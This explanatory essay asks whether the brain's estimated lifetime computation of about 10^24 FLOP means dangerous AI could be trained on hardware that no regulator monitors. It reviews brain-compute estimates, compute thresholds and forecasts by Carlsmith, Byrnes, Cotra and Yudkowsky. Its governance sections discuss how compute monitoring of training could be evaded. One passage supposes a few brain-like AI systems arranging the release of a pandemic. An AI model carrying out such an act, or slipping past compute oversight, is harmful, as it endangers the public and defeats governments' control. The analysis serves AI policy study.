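# Human-brain learning efficiency and the training compute needed for dangerous AI

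## The argument and the quantities it uses

Developers build the most capable AI systems by training them, which means running a very long calculation that adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well. For the leading systems, this calculation fills a large data centre and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Some people who think about AI policy find this reassuring. They reason that if a dangerous system can only come from a run of that size, a government that monitors the big data centres will see the run in time to stop it.

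The human brain is the usual reason to doubt that dangerous AI will always need large amounts of training compute. A newborn becomes a skilled adult in about thirty years, and by a common estimate the brain performs about 10^24 (a trillion trillion) elementary operations in that time. AI companies use several hundred times as many to train their largest models. So it seems possible to reach human ability with far less computation than developers now use. If they someday find algorithms that learn as much from each operation as the brain does, a system of human ability might be trained on hardware that no regulator monitors.

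### Why governments would watch training

Governments would find it much harder to control the use of AI systems than their creation, as Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains in *The Closing Window* (2026). Training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs (chips that do many calculations at once), but a few GPUs can then run it. The finished model is also just a file, and the largest models that anyone can download are about one terabyte, which fits on a single hard drive. A state that had trained a dangerous model and then deleted it could not prove to its rivals that no copy survived.

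Barnett therefore starts from a regime that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 to intervene before the model exists. States would ban training runs above a certain size, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and restrict research that would make small runs more powerful. Present conditions favour this plan because a few factories make nearly all advanced chips and relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power.

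According to Barnett, a limit on the size of training runs works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and any model someone can train below the limit is harmless. The brain estimate casts doubt on both conditions.

The largest AI training projects today would be hard for an interested authority to overlook. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that collects data on AI development, estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, about $490 million, and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, as much as 31 average wind turbines generate in a year. Epoch warns that the estimate relies on vague public statements from xAI. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model* quotes an interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra the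 company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs.

### FLOP, training compute and thresholds

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying 3.2 by 1.5. The computer stores the numbers in a kind of scientific notation.

FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measures computing speed, while FLOP measures the total number of operations, just as kilometres per hour measure speed and kilometres measure distance. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. A common estimate for the brain is also 10^15 FLOP/s, which makes a brain roughly equivalent to one H100, but only in its rate of arithmetic.

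Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model. For GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, the estimate in Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* is 2.1 × 10^25. Companies often keep the figure to themselves, and outsiders then have two ways to work it out, which Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) sets out from Epoch's methodology. One begins with the machines:

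training compute = number of chips × seconds of training × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of its rated speed that a chip achieves in practice. Chips fall short of it because they spend part of their time waiting for memory and for other chips. Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours are about 8.9 × 10^11 seconds of chip time, which would give 8.9 × 10^26 FLOP at the rated speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. Epoch's estimate is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is consistent with the chips running at a little over half their rated speed.

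The other way begins with the model. For the commonest design, a dense transformer, in which every parameter takes part in every step, a standard shortcut is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training, repeats included. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to predict the next token, and about four more to trace the error back and correct the parameters. With 100 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, Info Data's own illustration, the answer is 6 × 10^23 FLOP. That happens to lie just under the figure for a human lifetime.

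Neither method is exact. Epoch AI had little information about Claude 3.7 Sonnet beyond Anthropic's comments that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and its estimate ranges from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold difference.

Inference means running a trained model to get outputs. It skips the correction step, so the 100-billion-parameter model above needs only about 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it generates. A single H100 at full speed could do that in a fraction of a millisecond.

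A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a law or treaty imposes duties on a training run or bans it. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI counted models above 10^26 FLOP, and the first it found was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. Epoch AI extrapolates to about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A fixed threshold covers more models as companies scale up. A run of 10^24 FLOP would fall below the EU threshold by a factor of ten.

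### Where 10^24 lies among real training runs

The estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 is more than a year old. It was already the largest on record in September 2025, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) opened for predictions on whether anyone would reach 10^27 before June 2027. A year later Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, although it also found that the training compute of frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. According to Info Data, the New York Times published a newer figure in October 2026, also from Epoch's estimates, of nearly 10^27 operations for GPT-6 Astra. The Grok 4 estimate is about 500 times the brain's total, and the Astra estimate is nearly 1,000 times that total. Larger runs that no outsider has estimated may well exist.

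The same New York Times figures, as Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, gives them, put GPT-1 at 18 quintillion operations.

| Learner | Total FLOP | Compared with a human lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | 1.8 × 10^19 | about 55,000 times less |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2.3 × 10^21 | about 430 times less |
| Human, birth to about age 30 | 10^24 | – |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 times more |
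| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 500 times more |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | nearly 10^27 | nearly 1,000 times more |

The training compute of OpenAI's models passed the total computation a human brain performs by adulthood somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-4. GPT-4 used twenty times that total but did not learn what a skilled adult can do, and the argument from the brain rests on this difference in learning efficiency.

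### The six premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s.
2. A person goes from birth to skilled adulthood in about 10^9 seconds, a little over thirty years. Multiplying the two gives 10^24 FLOP, and that much computation is therefore enough for a learner to reach human competence.
3. This learning does not rest on computation which evolution performed beforehand and which developers would have to repeat.
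4. Developers will eventually find algorithms that learn as efficiently as the brain does.
5. A run of 10^24 FLOP fits on hardware below the size that governments monitor.
6. No earlier and larger run will have given warning.

If all six hold, training compute stops being a means by which governments can see dangerous AI coming and restrain it.

The comparison tolerates fairly large errors in the estimate of the brain's speed. If the brain is ten times faster than estimated, a lifetime comes to 10^25 FLOP, which equals the European threshold but is still only a fiftieth of Grok 4's training compute. Leaving out evolution could be a larger error. If the genome carries the results of a search over hundreds of millions of years, 10^24 FLOP counts only the last part of the learning, and developers who start from nothing might need far more compute.

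The claim about future algorithms doesn't specify when they will arrive. The brain shows that learning this efficient is physically possible, but not that engineers will work out how to do it, let alone soon. Someone could accept the whole argument and still not expect such algorithms until the 2060s. The point about warning concerns the order of events. If companies with giant clusters build a dangerous system years before anyone can build one with little compute, governments will have been warned, and may have acted, by the time small training runs are enough.

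The list also leaves out the step from human ability to danger. Most skilled adults do not threaten civilisation, but a trained model can be copied and run in many places at once, without the thirty years it takes to produce another skilled adult. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that learns the way brains do, thinks that one or a few systems able to do original science at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann could probably arrange the manufacture and release of a new deadly pandemic. That is a higher bar than ordinary competence, although von Neumann's brain presumably used about the same amount of computation as other people's.

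### Who has made the argument

Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), used the brain estimate to argue against halting AI development for a long time. (Peter Barnett, a different researcher, wants governments to keep the power to impose such a halt.) Using the median from Joseph Carlsmith's study of the brain's computing power, Matthew Barnett concluded that it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP of computation, which then cost "on the order of $1 million". That price still looks right, since 10^24 FLOP is about a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4, which Epoch estimates cost $490 million. He expected the cost to keep falling as chips and algorithms improved, and inferred that a lasting ban would need something close to a global police state.

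Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) is mainly about inference. He gave a 75 per cent probability that a single gaming PC of January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, would be enough to run a human-level system, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), at human speed. He then observed that raising a newborn into a competent engineer of twenty takes only about twenty times as much computation as a year of that engineer's work. For AI, he cites a ratio of several hundred million, extrapolated from language models. If the brain's ratio applied to AI, people could train AGI from scratch on "abundant and untraceable hardware". His numbers are lower than the ones above. His figure for the brain is 10^14 FLOP/s, and twenty years at that speed comes to about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about what two dozen RTX 4090s could do in a year at full speed.

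Ajeya Cotra had already used the same multiplication, which she called the "lifetime anchor", in a 2020 forecasting report to estimate when transformative AI might arrive.

Byrnes doubted that his own point about training mattered much for governance. He argued that even if only a few closely watched companies could train an AGI, its weights (parameters) would eventually appear on the dark web, and others could then adapt it for a small fraction of the original cost. This is a serious objection if somebody has already trained a dangerous model. Under the regime Peter Barnett describes, nobody would have trained one, so there would be no weights to leak. Whether that regime held would then depend on how much compute training a dangerous model from scratch would take, and on who could obtain it.

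## How the figure of 10^24 operations is reached

The lifetime total of 10^24 FLOP is a length of time multiplied by a speed. The time is easy to measure and could be off by a factor of a few at most. The speed, 10^15 FLOP/s, is a best guess from the middle of a range that covers four powers of ten. To estimate the speed, Matthew Barnett and Ajeya Cotra both drew on a study that Joseph Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving.

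Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software. Neurons do no floating-point arithmetic, so "the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s" is shorthand for saying that a computer running at that speed could match the brain in this sense. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than thirty experts, most of them neuroscientists, and used four methods of estimation. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He asked readers to treat all his numbers as tentative.

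### Counting spikes

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to imitate the brain's parts. The main parts are about 10^11 neurons, cells that send brief electrical pulses, called spikes, down a long fibre. The fibre branches, and each branch ends at a synapse, a junction with another neuron. A spike that reaches a synapse raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. If the voltage passes a threshold, the receiving neuron fires its own spike. Carlsmith reasons that events inside a cell can affect what a person does only if they change the signals the cell sends to other cells. A computer that reproduced those signals could therefore ignore most of the chemistry inside cells.

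This gives a multiplication with three inputs:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

| | Synapses | Spikes per second | FLOP per spike | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10^14 | 0.1 | 1 | 10^13 FLOP/s |
| Middle | 3 × 10^14 | 0.3 | 10 | about 10^15 FLOP/s |
| High | 10^15 | 1 | 100 | 10^17 FLOP/s |

The low and high rows come from Carlsmith. The middle row gives the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, and the result matches his best guess.

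The number of synapses is based on estimates of 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. The firing rate is lower than many earlier writers assumed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, used 100 spikes per second in 1998 and arrived at 10^17 operations per second. Neurons can fire that fast in bursts, but doing so all the time would take too much energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second from every neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He put the average in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at 0.16 spikes per second. Energy limits may also rule out the top row of the table, because a brain might not be able to power 10,000 synapses per neuron at one spike per second.

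The third input, the number of FLOP per spike, is the hardest to pin down. In the simplest view, a spike adds the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron, which takes one FLOP. Low precision is enough, since most estimates of how finely the brain can distinguish synaptic strengths are well under 8 bits. But channels in the receiving cell open and close over some milliseconds, so the effect of a real spike is spread over time, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgets 40 FLOP per spike to model this. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 covers that budget and leaves room for unknown complications.

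Carlsmith then checks whether anything the multiplication leaves out would require far more computation. It omits the computation that determines whether each neuron fires. The brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation may have to update every neuron hundreds or thousands of times a second, whereas it can update a synapse only when a spike arrives. With a simple on-off rule applied every 10 milliseconds, 10^11 neurons need 10^13 FLOP/s. A model by Eugene Izhikevich that reproduces most known firing patterns needs 13 FLOP per millisecond for each neuron, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the electric currents through the cell's membrane, need about 10^17 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith thinks many computational neuroscientists would call that more detail than necessary. Firing therefore needs about as much computation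 as the synapses do.

Learning is a larger unknown, and it matters most here because the argument is about how much compute a brain uses to learn. There is no agreed account of how the brain adjusts its synapses, but Carlsmith gives several pieces of evidence that the adjustment takes little compute. The classic rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on either side of it, take perhaps three to five FLOP per update. Training an artificial network with backpropagation takes roughly twice the compute of running it without learning. The cortex uses more than half of its energy on ordinary signalling, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which keeps the total within the same range after rounding. The estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s therefore already includes learning, so the lifetime total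 needs no further multiplier for it.

The brain also signals in slower and less precise ways, such as through hormone-like molecules called neuropeptides and through glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Carlsmith doubts that these add much. A neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release one packet of neuropeptide, and by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron.

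Carlsmith considers the choice to count only spikes the weakest point in the multiplication. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. At a thousand steps per second and one FLOP per update, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, which is at or above the top of his range. He attributes the updates without spikes to engineering convenience, which seems right for synapses whose strength isn't changing but is less clear for synapses that are learning.

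### Scaling up from the eye

The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scales up the computing needed for that job to the whole brain. This avoids the question of what a synapse does.

The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in 1988 with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion ten times a second for each fibre, and he estimated from his experience with robot vision that each detection takes about 100 calculations. The retina therefore needs 10^9 calculations per second. The rest of the brain is a thousand to a million times bigger, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass, energy or synapses, so the whole brain would need between 10^12 and 10^15 calculations per second.

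The retina does much more than Moravec allowed for. It anticipates where a moving object will be, responds when an expected flash fails to come, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another. Neural networks fitted to recordings of real retinal cells capture more of this, but they need far more compute, at 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for one retina and 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for a brain. These figures depend heavily on how many cells are assumed to share a network. One network, fitted to salamander cells, uses about 20 billion FLOP to predict a second of activity, and nearly all of that is image processing done before any computation specific to individual cells. This comes to 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell if divided among the ten or so cells in a typical experiment, or about 10^7 if divided among 2,500 cells. Carlsmith used the second figure and said that he had no firm basis for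 choosing.

Evidence from image-recognition networks points the other way. The estimate in Carlsmith's shorter *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) starts from EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts a picture into one of a thousand categories using about 10^9 FLOP. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching them takes 10^10 FLOP/s. The visual cortex holds perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons. If it did nothing but recognise pictures, the whole brain would need only 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s. But it also contributes to movement, prediction and learning, and people recognise far more than a thousand kinds of thing and are harder to fool. If sorting pictures took up only 1 per cent of the visual cortex's capacity, the estimate for the whole brain would rise to 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Nobody knows the right percentage, and Carlsmith treats the result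 only as weak evidence that his mechanistic range isn't much too low.

### Energy and communication

Carlsmith's limit method gives an upper bound on the brain's computation. Landauer's principle holds that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, which depends only on temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which caps the number of bits it can erase each second. In 2016, Anders Sandberg calculated this cap as about 2 × 10^22 bits per second. His energy per bit, 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, looks too low, since the standard formula gives about 3 × 10^-21 at body temperature. With that value, the cap is about 7 × 10^21.

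The brain probably works far below this limit. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and nerve cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum energy. If that held for the whole brain, it would handle between 7 × 10^13 and 7 × 10^16 bits per second, which is within Carlsmith's mechanistic range, though a bit is not a FLOP. Byrnes gives a reason for this inefficiency in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. A fibre that carries a spike uses energy in proportion to its length, but it only moves a bit and computes nothing. Carlsmith thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more FLOP/s than the limit method allows, but he does not consider the method conclusive, because Landauer's principle limits what the brain does, and a digital computer might need many FLOP to reproduce a physical process that takes the brain almost no energy.

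The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information around. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimated that the brain's signals cross between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 connections each second. The handful of computers it examined crossed about 1.7 billion such connections per second for every 10^12 FLOP/s. If the brain had the same balance of communication and arithmetic, it would have 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but there's no strong reason to think it does. Engineers give supercomputers a lot of arithmetic relative to communication because arithmetic takes few resources on silicon. In the brain, every synapse both carries and processes signals, so the balance may be quite different. Carlsmith had not vetted this estimate and mentioned it mainly to prompt further work.

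### The case for a lower figure

Byrnes accepts the mechanistic method but disputes its inputs. He traces the figure of 10^15 synapses to an unexplained number in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, and to a calculation that rounds up several numbers and treats every neuron like the large pyramidal cells of the cortex, which have thousands of synapses each. He considers 10^14 a much better guess. He also prefers 0.1 spikes per second to 1, because the neurons that fire fast are small and have a small share of the synapses. He thinks one FLOP per spike is enough. These revisions give 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

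His larger objection is to counting synapses at all. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate a pocket calculator, transistor by transistor, while the simulated calculator multiplies them. Both methods give the right answer, but the simulation takes thousands of times as much computation. In December 2025 Byrnes added the example of a programmer who tried to write a perfectly faithful emulator of the Super Nintendo, a games console whose chip ran at about 3 megahertz. The programmer needed a 3-gigahertz PC to run it at full speed, while emulators that were good enough to play the games had run on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s.

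Carlsmith raises the same objection to his own method. An Nvidia V100, a chip that was current when he wrote, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 clock cycles a second. An observer who didn't understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that it does 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the actual figure of about 10^14. Estimating the brain's computation by counting spikes may lead to the same mistake. Some direct evidence for this comes from recordings of local networks of thousands of neurons, whose activity often follows only about ten independent patterns. This could mean that many neurons carry the same signal to protect against noise, which a computer wouldn't need to do. Carlsmith wrote that he would look into this topic first if he had more time.

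Byrnes uses a discount of about a factor of 100, and says he is giving no justification for it. Applied to his own range of 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, it would put the brain at 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s. Twenty years at that speed is less computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. His argument doesn't depend on a figure that low, and he gives 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound.

But we can tell that transistors are the wrong level at which to describe a calculator because we know what a calculator is for. For most brain circuits, neuroscientists don't know what task the circuit performs, so they can't tell which details matter to it or whether synapses are the wrong level. The microscopic worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations.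 Carlsmith adds that modelling the wrong level could also make the estimate too low.

Byrnes also lists ways he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thinks the most likely is that AI researchers will miss some principle by which the brain saves computation, and will make up for it with scale. That would undermine the claim that developers can match the brain's efficiency, but not the estimate for the brain itself. When he revisited the essay in June 2024, he withdrew some claims about how much the brain stores but stood by his conclusions on computing power.

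### The case for a higher figure

The most serious evidence that 10^15 is too low comes from a 2020 preprint by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London. They measured the complexity of a single neuron by how large an artificial network must be to imitate it. They fed random patterns of synaptic input to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex and recorded when it fired and how its voltage changed. Then they trained artificial networks of different sizes to predict those outputs from the same inputs, millisecond by millisecond.

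Small networks failed to imitate the cell, and a good match took seven layers with 128 channels (parallel sets of artificial units) in each. That network distinguished milliseconds with a spike from those without one almost perfectly and accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in the cell's voltage. When one kind of receptor, called NMDA, was removed from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could imitate it. Most of the difficulty therefore came from the NMDA receptors, whose effects last longer than those of other receptors and depend on the voltage around them.

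Carlsmith extended this result to the whole brain. The seven-layer network does about 10 million multiplications, each with an addition, to predict one millisecond of a neuron's activity. That is 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, counting both operations. With 10^11 neurons, the brain would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times his best guess. A human lifetime would then come to 2 × 10^30 FLOP, thousands of times the largest training run on record. That figure would not support an argument that dangerous AI will take little compute to train.

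There are good reasons to think this number may be too high. The researchers regard their network as an upper limit and expect that smaller ones could do the job. They trained it to imitate a simulated neuron on random input and to match the exact timing of every spike, although the brain may often need only the average rate. The computation needed to predict a system is also a poor guide to how much the system can compute. Forecasters need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, for example, but nobody could use the hurricane as a computer of similar power.

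A neuron's shape also suggests a limit on the compute it needs. A neuron receives its input on dendrites, branches that join on the way to the cell body and can do some processing of their own. Dario Amodei, who was then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now runs Anthropic, argued that this processing can't add much, because a tree has no more places where branches can process their input than it has inputs. In Carlsmith's example, a neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one threshold rule takes 1,010 FLOP, if the rule takes 10. With ten branches that each add up 100 inputs and apply their own rule before the cell body combines the results, the total is 1,120. Even with a branch for every input, the increase is only about elevenfold. These figures count every input at every step. The limit is weaker in Carlsmith's own budget, where synapses use no compute until a spike arrives,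 so a hundred branches updated every millisecond could raise the total a hundredfold.

Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed trying to teach a single living neuron to recognise handwritten digits, since a network of this size can learn to do so. If the neuron learned, that would be strong evidence that simple counts of spikes miss most of the brain's computing power. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, was very sceptical that a neuron could learn the task.

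### From a second to a lifetime

The choices about time make little difference to the total. Thirty years is 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, and Byrnes's figure of twenty years is 6.3 × 10^8. Leaving out a third of that for sleep would reduce it to 4.2 × 10^8, though this is doubtful because neurons keep firing during sleep. Byrnes also suggests that the brain spends about half its computation on things that don't matter for reasoning, such as smell. With all three reductions, the lifetime total is 2 × 10^23, about a fifth of the usual figure.

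Leaving out the cerebellum would lower the total only slightly further. This structure at the back of the brain contains about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons, and some people are born without it, in a few reported cases with little effect on their intelligence. But the mechanistic method mostly counts activity at synapses, and the cerebellum accounts for only about 10 per cent of the brain's mass, less than 10 per cent of its energy use, and perhaps a similarly small share of its synapses.

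The uncertainty about speed carries through the multiplication unchanged. The table compares each lifetime total with Grok 4's estimated training compute.

| Basis for the brain's speed | FLOP/s | FLOP in 10^9 seconds | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike counting, low end | 10^13 | 10^22 | 50,000 times less |
| Byrnes's upper bound | 10^14 | 10^23 | 5,000 times less |
| Carlsmith's best guess | 10^15 | 10^24 | 500 times less |
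| Spike counting, high end | 10^17 | 10^26 | 5 times less |
| Communication | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 | 50 to 2 times less |
| Networks fitted to the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 | 10^25 to 10^29 | 50 times less to 200 times more |
| Network fitted to one cortical neuron | 2 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^30 | 4,000 times more |

Carlsmith's mechanistic range puts a human lifetime between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. The argument about small training runs is strong at the low end of that range and weak at the high end. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about four times as much compute as GPT-2 did. A run of 10^26 is ten times the European Union's threshold and would still be one of the larger training runs in the world. The ends of the range are less likely than the middle, because each requires all three inputs to be extreme in the same direction.

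The number of synapses and the firing rate each account for a factor of ten in the ten-thousandfold spread, and the number of FLOP per spike accounts for the remaining factor of a hundred. More careful synapse counts and longer recordings from more neurons could narrow the first two, but better measurement alone won't settle the FLOP per spike, because that depends on which details of a neuron's behaviour the brain uses. The two largest proposed corrections both concern this input. The figure falls by a factor of 100 or more if Byrnes is right that an engineer could write the brain's algorithm directly, without simulating neurons, and rises by a factor of two million if a single neuron really does the work of a seven-layer network.

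## What the figure bounds and what it does not

Suppose neuroscientists settled the brain's speed at exactly 10^15 FLOP/s. People could still draw very different conclusions from the lifetime total of 10^24 FLOP. Writers on the subject call it a "bound" or an "anchor" for human-level AI, and they use those words for at least four different claims:

1. An upper bound on the minimum: some algorithm can learn what a skilled adult knows with 10^24 FLOP or less.
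2. A lower bound: no algorithm can do it with less than 10^24 FLOP.
3. An estimate: the developers who first build such a system will use about 10^24 FLOP.
4. A date: such a system will arrive when developers can afford 10^24 FLOP.

The brain supports only an upper bound on the compute that the most efficient possible algorithm would need to learn what a skilled adult knows. People do become skilled adults, so that amount is at most 10^24. The best algorithm known today needs at least as much as the most efficient possible one, but this leaves open whether it needs more or less than 10^24. A date depends on how much compute today's best algorithm needs and how much developers can afford, and neither can be estimated from the brain.

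The upper bound applies to computers as well as brains. In principle, a computer could simulate a newborn's brain neuron by neuron, in the detail that Carlsmith's estimate allows for, and give it the experiences of a child. After 10^24 FLOP, the simulated brain would be that of a skilled adult. Nobody knows a newborn's wiring well enough to try this, but the bound only concerns what is possible. It does not include the computation evolution used to produce that wiring.

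### How an argument slides from one claim to another

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) retells the best-known case, a forecast by Hans Moravec. In 1988, Moravec put the brain at about 10^13 operations per second. He projected that supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010 and expected human-level AI at around the same time. Supercomputers passed 10^13 operations per second well before 2010, but nobody knew what program to run on them. Moravec had based his date on the brain's compute without asking how much compute the algorithms of 2010 would need.

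The same mistake could lead a government to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and declare anything smaller harmless, on the grounds that a human brain needs that much. This would treat an upper bound on the compute needed as a lower bound. Anyone who expected GPT-4 to match a skilled adult because its training took more FLOP than a human lifetime was treating the upper bound as an estimate.

### Cotra's lifetime anchor

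Ajeya Cotra used the figure as an estimate, but she adjusted it heavily and then gave it little weight. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked how much compute developers would need to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. By transformative she meant, roughly, AI that would raise world economic growth from about 3 per cent a year to about 30 per cent. One of the six hypotheses she compared, the lifetime anchor, starts from 10^24 FLOP.

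Even if this was the right place to start, Cotra put the median requirement about a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP. One reason was that AI systems needed far more experience than people do. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about a hundred lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, had 10,000 lifetimes of practice. Paul Christiano had also found that human inventions typically take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make as their natural counterparts, and 10 to 1,000 times as much to run. Cotra thought training was more like making something than running it. Babies may also be born with expectations about faces, language and physical objects, which researchers would have to find a way to build into AI systems. She called the choice of a thousand somewhat arbitrary. *1.A4 Forecasting*, part of a textbook from the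 French AI safety centre CeSIA, gives her median as 10^28, possibly because she later cut off the low end of the distribution, which raises the median.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a probability of only about 5 per cent, partly because no company had yet trained transformative AI. If the anchor were right, there was a good chance that a company could already have done so for between $30 million and $1 billion, and many companies had that much money and an enormous incentive to spend it. She therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP, the amount used for AlphaStar, and partly discounted everything from there up to 10^27. This removed about 30 per cent of the anchor's probability before she weighed it against the other anchors.

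Cotra's other main reason for doubting the lifetime anchor was that larger networks need more training data. On 2020 trends, a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would need far more compute than the anchor allows, even if it learned from examples lasting less than a second. The anchor could hold only if a network thousands of times smaller than the brain were enough, or if researchers beat the trend by a huge margin within two to five years. She thought both unlikely.

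Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, answered these points for one scenario, in which the brain learns by a method fundamentally different from today's neural networks and researchers eventually understand it. He added that he didn't exactly believe these assumptions. In that scenario, we can learn little from trends in today's networks about how much data the new method will need. We can also learn little from the lack of a transformative system in 2020, because no company can use an algorithm that nobody has discovered. He thought training such a system could plausibly cost less than $10 million.

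Byrnes also objected that Cotra's thousandfold allowance counts human inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is already the amount of arithmetic a computer would need. On the chips Byrnes had in mind, doing that arithmetic would draw about 200 kilowatts, ten thousand times the brain's 20 watts. If engineers needed a thousand times as much arithmetic, the simulated brain would draw 200 megawatts. As in his example of the simulated calculator, he expects programming the brain's algorithm directly would take far less than 10^24 FLOP.

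Cotra and Byrnes can both be right, because Cotra estimated how much compute the methods of 2020 would need, while Byrnes described what might be possible after a discovery. Her 5 per cent is therefore not the probability that 10^24 FLOP is enough for some algorithm. Later events mildly support her on her own question. Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra have brought training compute close to her lifetime median of 10^27 FLOP, with better algorithms than those of 2020, and the world economy is not growing by 30 per cent a year. The support is only mild because growth could lag behind the technology.

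### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejects such estimates, whatever factor the forecaster applies. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that the first human-level AI will use 20 watts, or that it will appear once engineers can supply a computer with that much power. That comparison is obviously silly because we know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they will use computation just as differently, and that the FLOP comparison seems more reasonable only because we know less about how they compute.

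The gap between Grok 4's training and the brain is much larger in energy than in FLOP. A brain running on 20 watts for 10^9 seconds uses about 5.6 megawatt-hours. By Epoch's estimates, Grok 4's training used 310 gigawatt-hours, about 55,000 times as much, but only about 500 times as many FLOP. A forecast based on the brain's energy would therefore be off by a factor about a hundred times larger than one based on its FLOP.

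Yudkowsky thinks that the compute needed for human-level AI depends mainly on how much people know about building it. Nobody can plot how fast that knowledge grows, and nobody knows how much compute a given level of it would require. He uses biology only as a rough guide to the direction of change, from the compute that evolution used to produce brains, by one estimate more than 10^40 operations, towards the compute of a single brain. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step, lowered the requirement from the evolutionary figure by about ten orders of magnitude, and he expects further discoveries to lower it more.

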